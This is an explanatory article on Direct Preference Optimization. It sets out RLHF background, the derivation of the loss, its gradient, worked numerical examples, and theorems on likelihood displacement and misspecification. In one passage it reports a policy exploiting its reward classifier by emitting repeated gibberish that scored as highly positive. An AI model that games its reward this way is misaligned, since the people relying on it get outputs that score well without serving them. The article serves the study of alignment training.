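# Direct Preference Optimization: its loss function, its stability on small datasets, and whether it improves alignment with human preferences

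## How language models are trained on human comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgments of the form "this answer is better than that one". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. RLHF fits a separate network, the reward model, to the human judgments, and then trains the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgments, using a loss like that of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor trial and error.

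DPO keeps RLHF's training objective and its assumption about how people choose between two answers. Much of the argument over DPO concerns these two parts.

### The language model as a policy

A language model takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. Suppose that, after some question, a model gives probability 0.5 to "It" as the first token, 0.4 to "depends" after that, and 0.9 to a full stop. The response "It depends." then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

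$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Such products shrink quickly. A hundred tokens at probability 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so training programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The natural logarithms of the three token probabilities add up to about −1.7, which is the logarithm of 0.18. Each additional token lowers the sum, so a long response usually has a far lower log-probability than a short one, however good it is.

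In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. RLHF treats the language model as the policy and a whole response as one action, which is why $\pi$ denotes the model.

A language model pretrained on web text makes a poor assistant because it has learned only to continue documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers address this by collecting prompts with good responses and training the model to raise the log-probability of each response. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training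 method became standard, this stage used roughly 10,000 examples.

SFT trains a model to imitate example responses. Each example shows one acceptable response, but doesn't show which responses to avoid or which of two decent ones is better. Developers therefore follow SFT with preference training, which includes both RLHF and DPO. Many now add a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

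### Why people compare responses and do not score them

In an early version of the work reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI asked labellers to mark responses out of ten, but they abandoned this method. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently, so the researchers had to normalise the marks before combining them. Marks tended to bunch at values like 7 and 8, so a careless worker who always answered in that range could pass quality checks. The marks also drifted, because labellers adjusted their standards as training improved the model. Comparisons avoid most of these problems because labellers only have to choose the best of the responses on the screen. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful for training as absolute numbers.

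Human comparisons are noisy. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four texts at a time. Pairs of labellers picked the same text 38% of the time when judging positive sentiment and 46% of the time when judging summaries. Random choice would give 25%. Pairs of the researchers agreed only about 60% of the time.

Later work mostly uses two responses at a time. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label on the preferred one. For example, given the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?", a labeller might prefer "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one" to "It depends." This adds one record $(x, y_w, y_l)$ to the dataset, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing one. The record doesn't include how much better the winning response was, or why.

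### From comparisons to a reward model

To turn such records into a training signal, RLHF needs an assumption about where the labels come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

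$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the answer with the boiling times scores 1.5 and "It depends." scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) \approx 0.73$. Labellers should therefore pick the first answer in about 73 of 100 comparisons. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%, but no finite difference gives 100%.

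The Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the predictions. The derivation of DPO relies on this property. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. A stronger general claim would not be justified, because real preferences may not fit on a single scale.

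The hidden scores are unknown, so RLHF trains a network to estimate them. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. Training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

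If the reward model scores the winning egg answer 1 point above the losing one, the loss on that pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the winning answer scores 1 point below the losing one, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises the winning answer's score relative to the other. This is binary classification with the score difference as the input. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage. Developers commonly make one pass through the comparisons, because a large network can overfit a small set of human labels.

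### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, one could simply train the policy to produce whatever scores highest. RLHF instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of responses that the policy generates. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model this stage started from, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures this distance as the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities. If the reference model gives two responses 50% each and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37.

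The setting $\beta$ controls how much reward is subtracted as the policy moves away from the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that the policy makes ten times more probable than the reference model does loses 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 points of reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started.

An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues shows why the KL penalty is needed. They trained a policy to continue passages from novels in a cheerful tone. The reward came from a classifier trained to recognise positive product reviews. Without the penalty, the policy continued quite different passages with the same string of words, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% positive. The text was still gibberish when they added a bonus for more varied output.

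A reward model gives sensible scores only for text that resembles its training data, and without the penalty, optimisation will push the policy towards text that does not. The penalty keeps the policy producing text that the reward model can score sensibly. It also keeps responses coherent and on topic, which the reward in this case does not capture. It preserves variety too, because without it the best possible policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt.

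Besides a KL penalty, another protection is to keep collecting comparisons on the policy's newest responses and refit the reward model as they come in. When Ziegler and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained on a fixed set of comparisons. For the simpler task of imitating a style, fresh comparisons made no real difference. The result matters for DPO because its basic form uses a fixed set.

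### The reinforcement learning stage

The RLHF objective is an average over text that the policy generates. Because this text consists of discrete tokens, a sampled sentence does not change smoothly with the model's parameters, and ordinary backpropagation cannot compute gradients through the sampling step. Early RLHF systems mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead, a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017.

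In each round of PPO, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The update makes a response's tokens more probable if its reward is higher than the value model predicted, and less probable if it is lower. To limit how far any one batch can move the policy, PPO stops counting a token in the update once its probability has changed in the intended direction by more than some fraction, say 20%. The updated policy then generates responses for the next round.

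All this is expensive. The policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model are each roughly the size of a language model, and all of them have to run during training. Generating text inside the loop is slow: Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses per run. (GRPO, a later algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, saves memory by dropping the value model and comparing several responses to the same prompt with each other.)

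Training also requires choosing many settings, including the size of each update step, the batch size, the number of updates per batch, the limit on each update, $\beta$, and all the settings for training the value model. Results can vary even when these settings are fixed. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they had to add a controller that adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen distance.

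Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of the trouble with PPO to its noisy updates. Without a good estimate of the expected reward for each prompt, the updates vary widely in size and direction from sample to sample. A value model supplies this estimate, but it can be hard to train.

### What the 2023 paper claimed for DPO

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight", and said it needs no sampling during training and little tuning. They also wrote that it can align language models with human preferences "as well as or better than existing methods", including PPO. Their experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters.

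Stability could mean that runs with different seeds or settings give similar results, that training moves the probabilities of good and bad responses in the intended directions, or that the result holds up when the dataset is small or has wrong labels. Theorems can establish what minimises the DPO loss and how the error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The other questions require experiments in which researchers track the probabilities during training, or deliberately shrink or corrupt the dataset. The 2023 paper offers fairly limited evidence of stability, mainly that DPO did well with almost no tuning and that its results stayed fairly steady during training. Lambert recounts in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that other developers needed time to find the right data and settings, in particular surprisingly small update steps, and that popular DPO models began to appear only in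 October 2023.

Testing whether DPO improves alignment requires a measure of what people prefer, and each candidate measure has a weakness. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of human judgment, so they knew the true reward exactly but learned little about people. For summaries and dialogue, they used win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response. The judge was GPT-4, and they checked it against human volunteers on the summaries. Later comparisons of DPO with PPO on the same data are also evidence, as are developers' choices for the models they release. Human ratings are the most direct evidence, but they can support a statement about "human preferences" in general only to the extent that the raters agree with one another.

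## How the DPO loss is derived and what it does to a model

For the KL-penalised objective that RLHF uses, an exact formula gives the best policy as a function of the reward. Rearranging the formula gives the reward as a function of the best policy, and DPO uses this form to fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues do the algebra in about a page, and Lambert goes through it in smaller steps in *Lecture 6*.

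### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose that the reward $r$ is already known. RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward after the KL penalty. The penalty is itself an average over the policy's responses, so it can go under the same average as the reward. Dividing by $\beta$ and changing the sign then gives something to minimise for each prompt $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right]$$

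Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the last two terms merge into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\left( e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right) \right]$$

This looks like the KL divergence between the policy and the product inside the second logarithm. A KL divergence between two probability distributions is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. If the product were a probability distribution, the best policy would therefore be equal to it. It is not one, because its values over all possible responses do not add up to 1. The remedy is to divide it by their total:

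$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This division changes the objective only by $\log Z(x)$, which depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model but not on the policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The probability of each response is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

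Suppose the question about boiling eggs has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each of them 50%. The answer with the boiling times has a reward of 1.5, and "It depends." has a reward of 0.5. With $\beta$ at 1, the multipliers are 4.48 and 1.65, $Z$ is 3.07, and the best policy gives the two answers 73% and 27%. With $\beta$ at 0.5 the better answer gets 88%, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it gets 99.995%. A response that the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

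In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues credited the formula to earlier work, including a 2007 paper on robot control. RLHF developers had not used it to produce a policy because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of just 20 tokens. Sampling can estimate the sum, but it takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each prompt.

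### From the policy back to the reward

DPO avoids the sum by reading the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The unknown sum is still there, but it now stands in a term of its own that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in a difference this term cancels. Substituting the reward into the model gives the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$:

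$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigg( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \bigg)$$

The reward and $Z(x)$ no longer appear, leaving only the log-probabilities of two responses under two language models, which a computer can calculate in a few passes. $Z(x)$ cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt. With different prompts, the sums that define $Z$ would differ, and neither would cancel.

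The last step is maximum likelihood, which RLHF also uses to fit its reward model. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. It then adjusts the weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the dataset gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigg[ \log \sigma\bigg( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \bigg) \bigg]$$

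The first ratio measures how much more likely the preferred response is than the other under the policy, and the second measures the same for the reference model. Grouping the four probabilities by response instead gives each response an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. It equals the expression inside $\sigma$, so the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$.

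A partly trained policy can take the place of the optimal one in the formula because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Inserting $\hat r_\theta$ into the formula for the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives $\pi_\theta$ itself. Each update therefore changes the reward function and its optimal policy together. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this.

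### In what sense this is classification

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) formalize the classification problem behind the loss in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. The input is a pair of responses to a prompt, in any order. The label is +1 if the labeller chose the first response and −1 if the labeller chose the second. The classifier produces a score whose sign is its guess. In DPO, the score is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both the score and the label, so the loss doesn't depend on their order and can always be written with the preferred response first.

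The goal is to make as few wrong guesses as possible, but gradient-based training can't minimise this count directly, because it jumps when a score crosses zero and is flat everywhere else. Classifiers therefore minimise a convex substitute. DPO uses the logistic loss, as in logistic regression. Tang and colleagues show that using the hinge loss from support vector machines instead gives the core of a method called SLiC, and that using the squared loss gives one called IPO.

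These methods differ a good deal in how they treat pairs that the model already gets right. In Tang and colleagues' formulation, the hinge loss is zero at any margin of 1 or more, so pairs beyond that point have no further influence. The squared loss is also zero at a margin of 1 but rises to 4 at a margin of 3, so training pulls larger margins back towards 1. DPO's loss is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and still falling. No finite margin minimises it, so if the model can get every pair right, training keeps pushing the margins towards infinity.

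Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, explain this in terms of labels. They turn the two implicit rewards into two class probabilities and show that DPO is the standard cross-entropy loss with a target of 100% for the preferred response, which the logistic function never reaches. With a target of 90%, which makes sense when some labels are wrong, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2. This variant is called conservative DPO.

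DPO trains a language model on a classification task, but unlike with a spam filter, the developer wants the text the model generates rather than the classifications. A low loss means that the model orders the dataset's pairs correctly, relative to the reference model. This is only indirect evidence about what the model will write.

### Whether the change of variables loses anything

A separate reward model can in principle be any function of prompt and response, whereas DPO's implicit reward must have the form $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. In Theorem 1, Rafailov and colleagues address whether this restriction prevents DPO from learning some preferences.

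Two reward functions are equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. For example, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 for the two egg answers are equivalent to scores of 101.5 and 100.5. Equivalent rewards make the same Bradley-Terry predictions, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies every $e^{r/\beta}$ by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(x)$ removes that factor. DPO therefore only needs to be able to represent one member of each class of equivalent rewards.

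Theorem 1 shows that it can, and a further proposition shows that each class has exactly one such member. The proof subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function. In the egg example with $\beta$ at 1, $\log Z$ is 1.12, so the scores of 1.5 and 0.5 become 0.38 and −0.62. These are the logarithms of 73%/50% and 27%/50%, the ratios between the best policy and the reference model. Starting from 101.5 and 100.5 gives a $\log Z$ of 101.12 and the same two results. The form therefore selects the one reward in each class for which $Z(x)$ equals 1.

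The theorem requires a positive $\beta$ and a reference model that gives every response some probability. The usual output layer of a language model guarantees the second condition, although the probabilities may be very small. The more demanding assumption is that the policy can be any probability distribution, which the paper's appendix states as "a general non-parametric policy class". A real network has a fixed number of weights and can represent only some distributions, so the best reward may have no matching policy and the guarantee can fail.

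Theorem 1 also covers only which rewards DPO can express. Whether training finds the right one depends on the data and the optimisation. Tang and colleagues prove that, for DPO and the related losses, a policy that globally minimises the loss is also the optimal KL-penalised policy for a reward that globally minimises the corresponding reward-model loss. Real training runs stop well before any global minimum, so this result describes the target of DPO training more than the policy a run produces.

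The derivation also extends to rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley-Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each choice, the chance of picking a response is $e^r$ for that response divided by the sum of $e^r$ over those still available. Every term contains the same power of $Z(x)$, which cancels as before. If three responses have implicit rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.49, compared with one in six if the order were random. Lambert notes that developers use this version far less than the pairwise one.

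### What an update does

The gradient of the loss shows how each training step changes the model. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ with respect to the margin $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms disappear from the derivative of the margin, and the result is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

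Each training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down, with equal weight. If the two responses begin with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel, and the update comes entirely from the words after the shared opening.

The factor $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ is the pair's weight. It equals the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. At a margin of −3, where the model has the pair badly the wrong way round, the weight is 0.95. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. (One line in the paper's appendix prints the margin with the sign reversed, which would give the most weight to the pairs that are already right. The formula in the main text is the correct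 one, and Lambert's derivation agrees with it.)

The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight. Without it, updates would keep raising one log-probability and lowering the other by the same amount, however far the policy had moved. Rafailov and colleagues tested a method like this, unlikelihood training, on summarizing Reddit posts, and it produced long strings of the word "when". They attributed this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. A log-probability has no lower bound, so the method can always reduce its loss further by making the dispreferred response less likely, which damages the rest of the model's language. In DPO, the gain shrinks as the margin grows, so the weight partly replaces the KL penalty used in RLHF.

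The weight depends only on the model's current margin, not on how strongly the labeller felt, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one receive the same weight at the start of training. Several later variants of DPO also account for the strength of the preference.

### A worked example

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred response −38. The reference model is then about 7.4 times more likely to produce the worse response. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are 0. The loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. Every DPO run starts with the same rewards, loss and weight on every pair, because the rewards are measured relative to the reference model.

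The table compares the start with two possible results of training.

| | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, dispreferred | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Outcome A | −35 | −43 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Outcome B | −42 | −50 | −0.2 and −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

In outcome A, the preferred response has become about 150 times more likely and the dispreferred response about 150 times less likely, as intended. In outcome B, the preferred response has become 7.4 times less likely, and the dispreferred response has dropped even further. The loss and the weight are the same in both cases because they depend only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. Outcome B is an example of likelihood displacement, which researchers have measured in real training runs.

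Asadi and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss constraining only the ratio of the two probabilities in each pair, which isn't enough to determine both. In an example based on theirs, $\beta$ is 1, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 2% and the dispreferred one 1%, and the target is odds of ten to one. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the other. Probabilities of 40% and 2%, both higher than at the start, meet this condition, but so do 0.4% and 0.02%, both lower. As long as the ratio stays at 20, both probabilities can fall towards zero without increasing the loss.

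They remedy this by adding a second condition. One version adds a penalty when the sum of the two log-probabilities departs from its value under the reference model. If the sum stays fixed, one log-probability can rise only if the other falls. In the table, the sum starts at −78, stays there in outcome A and drops to −92 in outcome B, so the penalty would apply only to B.

Probabilities over all responses add up to 1, so any probability the two responses lose in outcome B must go to others. The DPO loss on this pair is the same whether those others are better answers than either of the two or nonsense. RLHF's KL penalty averages over responses that the policy itself generates, so it would rise if the policy began producing some strange third response far more often than the reference model does. DPO evaluates the log-ratios only on responses in the dataset. Accordingly, Tang and colleagues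 find that the restraint DPO imposes generally differs from the KL penalty it derives from, even though the two agree at the ideal optimum.

In this example, the policy must raise the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one by more than 2 before the preferred response becomes the more likely one. That threshold corresponds to a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598. At a margin of 0.1, the pair already counts as correctly classified under DPO, but the model is still more likely to produce the dispreferred response.

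Developers can watch for both problems during training. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the figures that this widely used training library records: the average implicit reward of the preferred responses, the same average for the dispreferred responses, the average margin, and the share of pairs with a positive margin. The last two figures are identical for the table's two outcomes, but the implicit reward of the preferred response is 0.5 in A and −0.2 in B. A negative value means that the response has become less likely than it was under the reference model.

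### The algorithm and its settings

In the paper's standard procedure, the developer samples two responses to each prompt from the SFT model, has people choose between them, and trains a copy of the SFT model on the resulting pairs, with the original as the reference. In practice, developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues use that model as the reference if it is available. Otherwise, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses alone and use the result as both the reference and the starting point for DPO training.

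They needed this step for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of 170,000 dialogues whose responses came from an unknown language model. The step is meant to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the model that wrote the responses. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, similarly warns that the starting model should already be familiar with the kind of text in the preference data.

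The loss itself takes only a few lines of code. For every pair in a batch, the program does the following:

1. It adds up the policy's token log-probabilities for each response and subtracts the dispreferred total from the preferred one.
2. It does the same with the reference model.
3. It subtracts the reference model's difference from the policy's difference and multiplies by $\beta$ to get the margin.
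4. It computes −log σ(margin), averages over the batch, and updates the policy by ordinary backpropagation.

In outcome A of the example, the policy's difference is 8 and the reference model's is −2. Subtracting gives 10, and multiplying by 0.1 gives the margin of 1.

The responses and the reference model never change, so the reference log-probabilities don't either. A developer can compute and store them once, before training, and then train with only the policy in memory. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory by about half.

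By default, Rafailov and colleagues use a $\beta$ of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs, and a learning rate that rises steadily from zero to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. The optimiser is RMSprop, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. At this batch size, one pass through 170,000 pairs takes about 2,700 updates. For the Reddit summaries, they raised $\beta$ to 0.5 and kept the other settings. These values have lasted fairly well. Thinking Machines also recommends starting with a $\beta$ of 0.1, and a learning rate below the one used for SFT.

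The setting $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to reach a given margin. For a margin of 1, the gap between the two log-probabilities must widen by 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 2 when $\beta$ is 0.5. With a larger $\beta$, the weights therefore shrink after a smaller change, and the policy stays closer to the reference model. In outcome A, if $\beta$ were 0.5, the weight would be 0.007 instead of 0.27, and the pair would have almost no further influence on training.

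Lambert describes the distance from the reference model in DPO as static because the developer fixes it in advance through $\beta$ and the data, whereas some reinforcement learning systems adjust the penalty during training. This is true of the loss's optimal solution when the labels are noisy enough to make that solution finite. If each pair occurs once, with a hard label, and the model can rank every pair correctly, the optimal margin is infinite. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and when training stops, as well as on $\beta$. Asadi and colleagues similarly note that developers commonly stop early to keep the model from overfitting to hard labels.

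### Why the authors expected it to be stable

DPO removes the reward model, the value model and the generation of text during training that RLHF with PPO requires, along with their settings. It uses two networks instead of four, or one if the developer stores the reference log-probabilities. Training is then close to supervised fine-tuning with a different loss.

Rafailov and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect steadier training. They rewrite the objective that PPO maximises, using the reward that Theorem 1 selects from each equivalence class:

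$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Apart from the middle term, this is the ordinary RLHF objective. The middle term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not change which policy is best. It does affect how noisy the updates are, because it acts as a baseline, a measure of how much reward the reference model could be expected to earn on the prompt.

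A baseline helps, for example, when all reasonable answers to one prompt score about 8 and those to another score about −3. Without a baseline, an update makes any sampled answer to the first prompt more likely, including a comparatively poor one that scored 7.5, and makes even the best answer to the second prompt less likely. These errors would cancel out over a very large number of samples, but a training batch contains only one or a few responses to each prompt, so the updates vary widely from batch to batch. With a baseline of 8 for the first prompt, the answer that scored 7.5 counts as slightly below average.

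In PPO, the value model estimates this baseline. Some earlier systems instead subtracted the score of a human-written response to the same prompt, which estimates an average from a single sample. DPO needs no baseline because it subtracts one response's implicit reward from the other's, which cancels anything that depends only on the prompt.

The fixed dataset should help as well. In PPO the policy generates its own training data, so a bad update leads to bad samples, which are then used in the next update. The reward model may also give misleading scores to the new text. In DPO the pairs and labels stay the same throughout training, and the program can compute the exact gradient for each batch, so the only sampling noise comes from the choice of pairs.

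This is a good argument that DPO's updates will be less noisy than PPO's, but it is weaker against more recent reinforcement learning methods that also avoid using a value model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including GRPO. Low noise also doesn't determine where training leads, since a run can descend smoothly to either outcome A or outcome B. The fixed dataset keeps the updates steady, but if the policy starts to produce a kind of response that is absent from the data, there are no labels to show whether those responses are good, so training can't correct them.

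## Theorems on when DPO matches reward-based training

DPO's derivation guarantees the same policy as RLHF only under ideal conditions. Labellers must choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the policy must be able to represent any probability distribution, and the comparisons must cover every response the policy might give. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that under these conditions the two methods reach the same policy if both find the exact optimum from unlimited comparisons.

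Other theorems drop the condition on the policy or the one on coverage. Most still assume unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry labels and a perfect optimiser, so collecting more data would not remove the gaps they establish. None covers preferences that a single score cannot represent.

### Policies that cannot express the true reward

A network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it can represent only a small subset of all reward functions as implicit rewards. If the true reward lies outside this subset, no setting of the weights can reproduce how often labellers choose each response. Statisticians call such a model misspecified.

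Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in this situation. It picks the implicit reward whose predicted choices come closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by the number of times $n$ that labellers compared it:

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{\hat r} \sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\Big\|\,P_{\hat r}(y \succ y' \mid x)\Big)$$

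Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $P_r$ is the Bradley-Terry prediction under a reward $r$, and the minimum is over the implicit rewards the network can express. If $r^*$ is among them, every term can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, a better fit on some pairs means a worse fit on others, and the most frequent pairs largely determine the result.

They illustrate this with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, $t$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1, in that order. Training starts at $t = 0$, where each response has a probability of one third. Raising $t$ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

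Suppose almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses. Their rewards differ by 1, so labellers choose the first 73% of the time. Their implicit rewards differ by $\beta t$, so DPO fits the labels by setting $\beta t = 1$, which gives $t = 0.2$ when $\beta = 5$. The model has correctly learned that the first response is better than the third, but it can only fit this preference by making the best response less likely. The table shows the results for this and other mixtures of comparisons, and for RLHF with the true reward.

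| Comparisons | $t$ | Probability of the best response | Average reward | Average reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0 | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Almost all first against third | 0.20 | 27% | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Almost all first against second | −0.10 | 37% | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Almost all second against third | −0.40 | 47% | 2.16 | 1.90 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.09 | 36% | 2.03 | 2.02 |
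| RLHF with the true reward | −0.11 | 37% | 2.04 | 2.02 |

In the second row, DPO has made the model worse than before training, even though every label came from the true reward and the loss is at its minimum. RLHF can't do this if its reward model is accurate, because it can always leave the policy unchanged, which incurs no KL penalty. When most comparisons are between the second and third responses, DPO raises the average reward but moves the policy so far that the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

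In this failure, the best response becomes less likely relative to a worse one. This is more serious than likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response still becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one.

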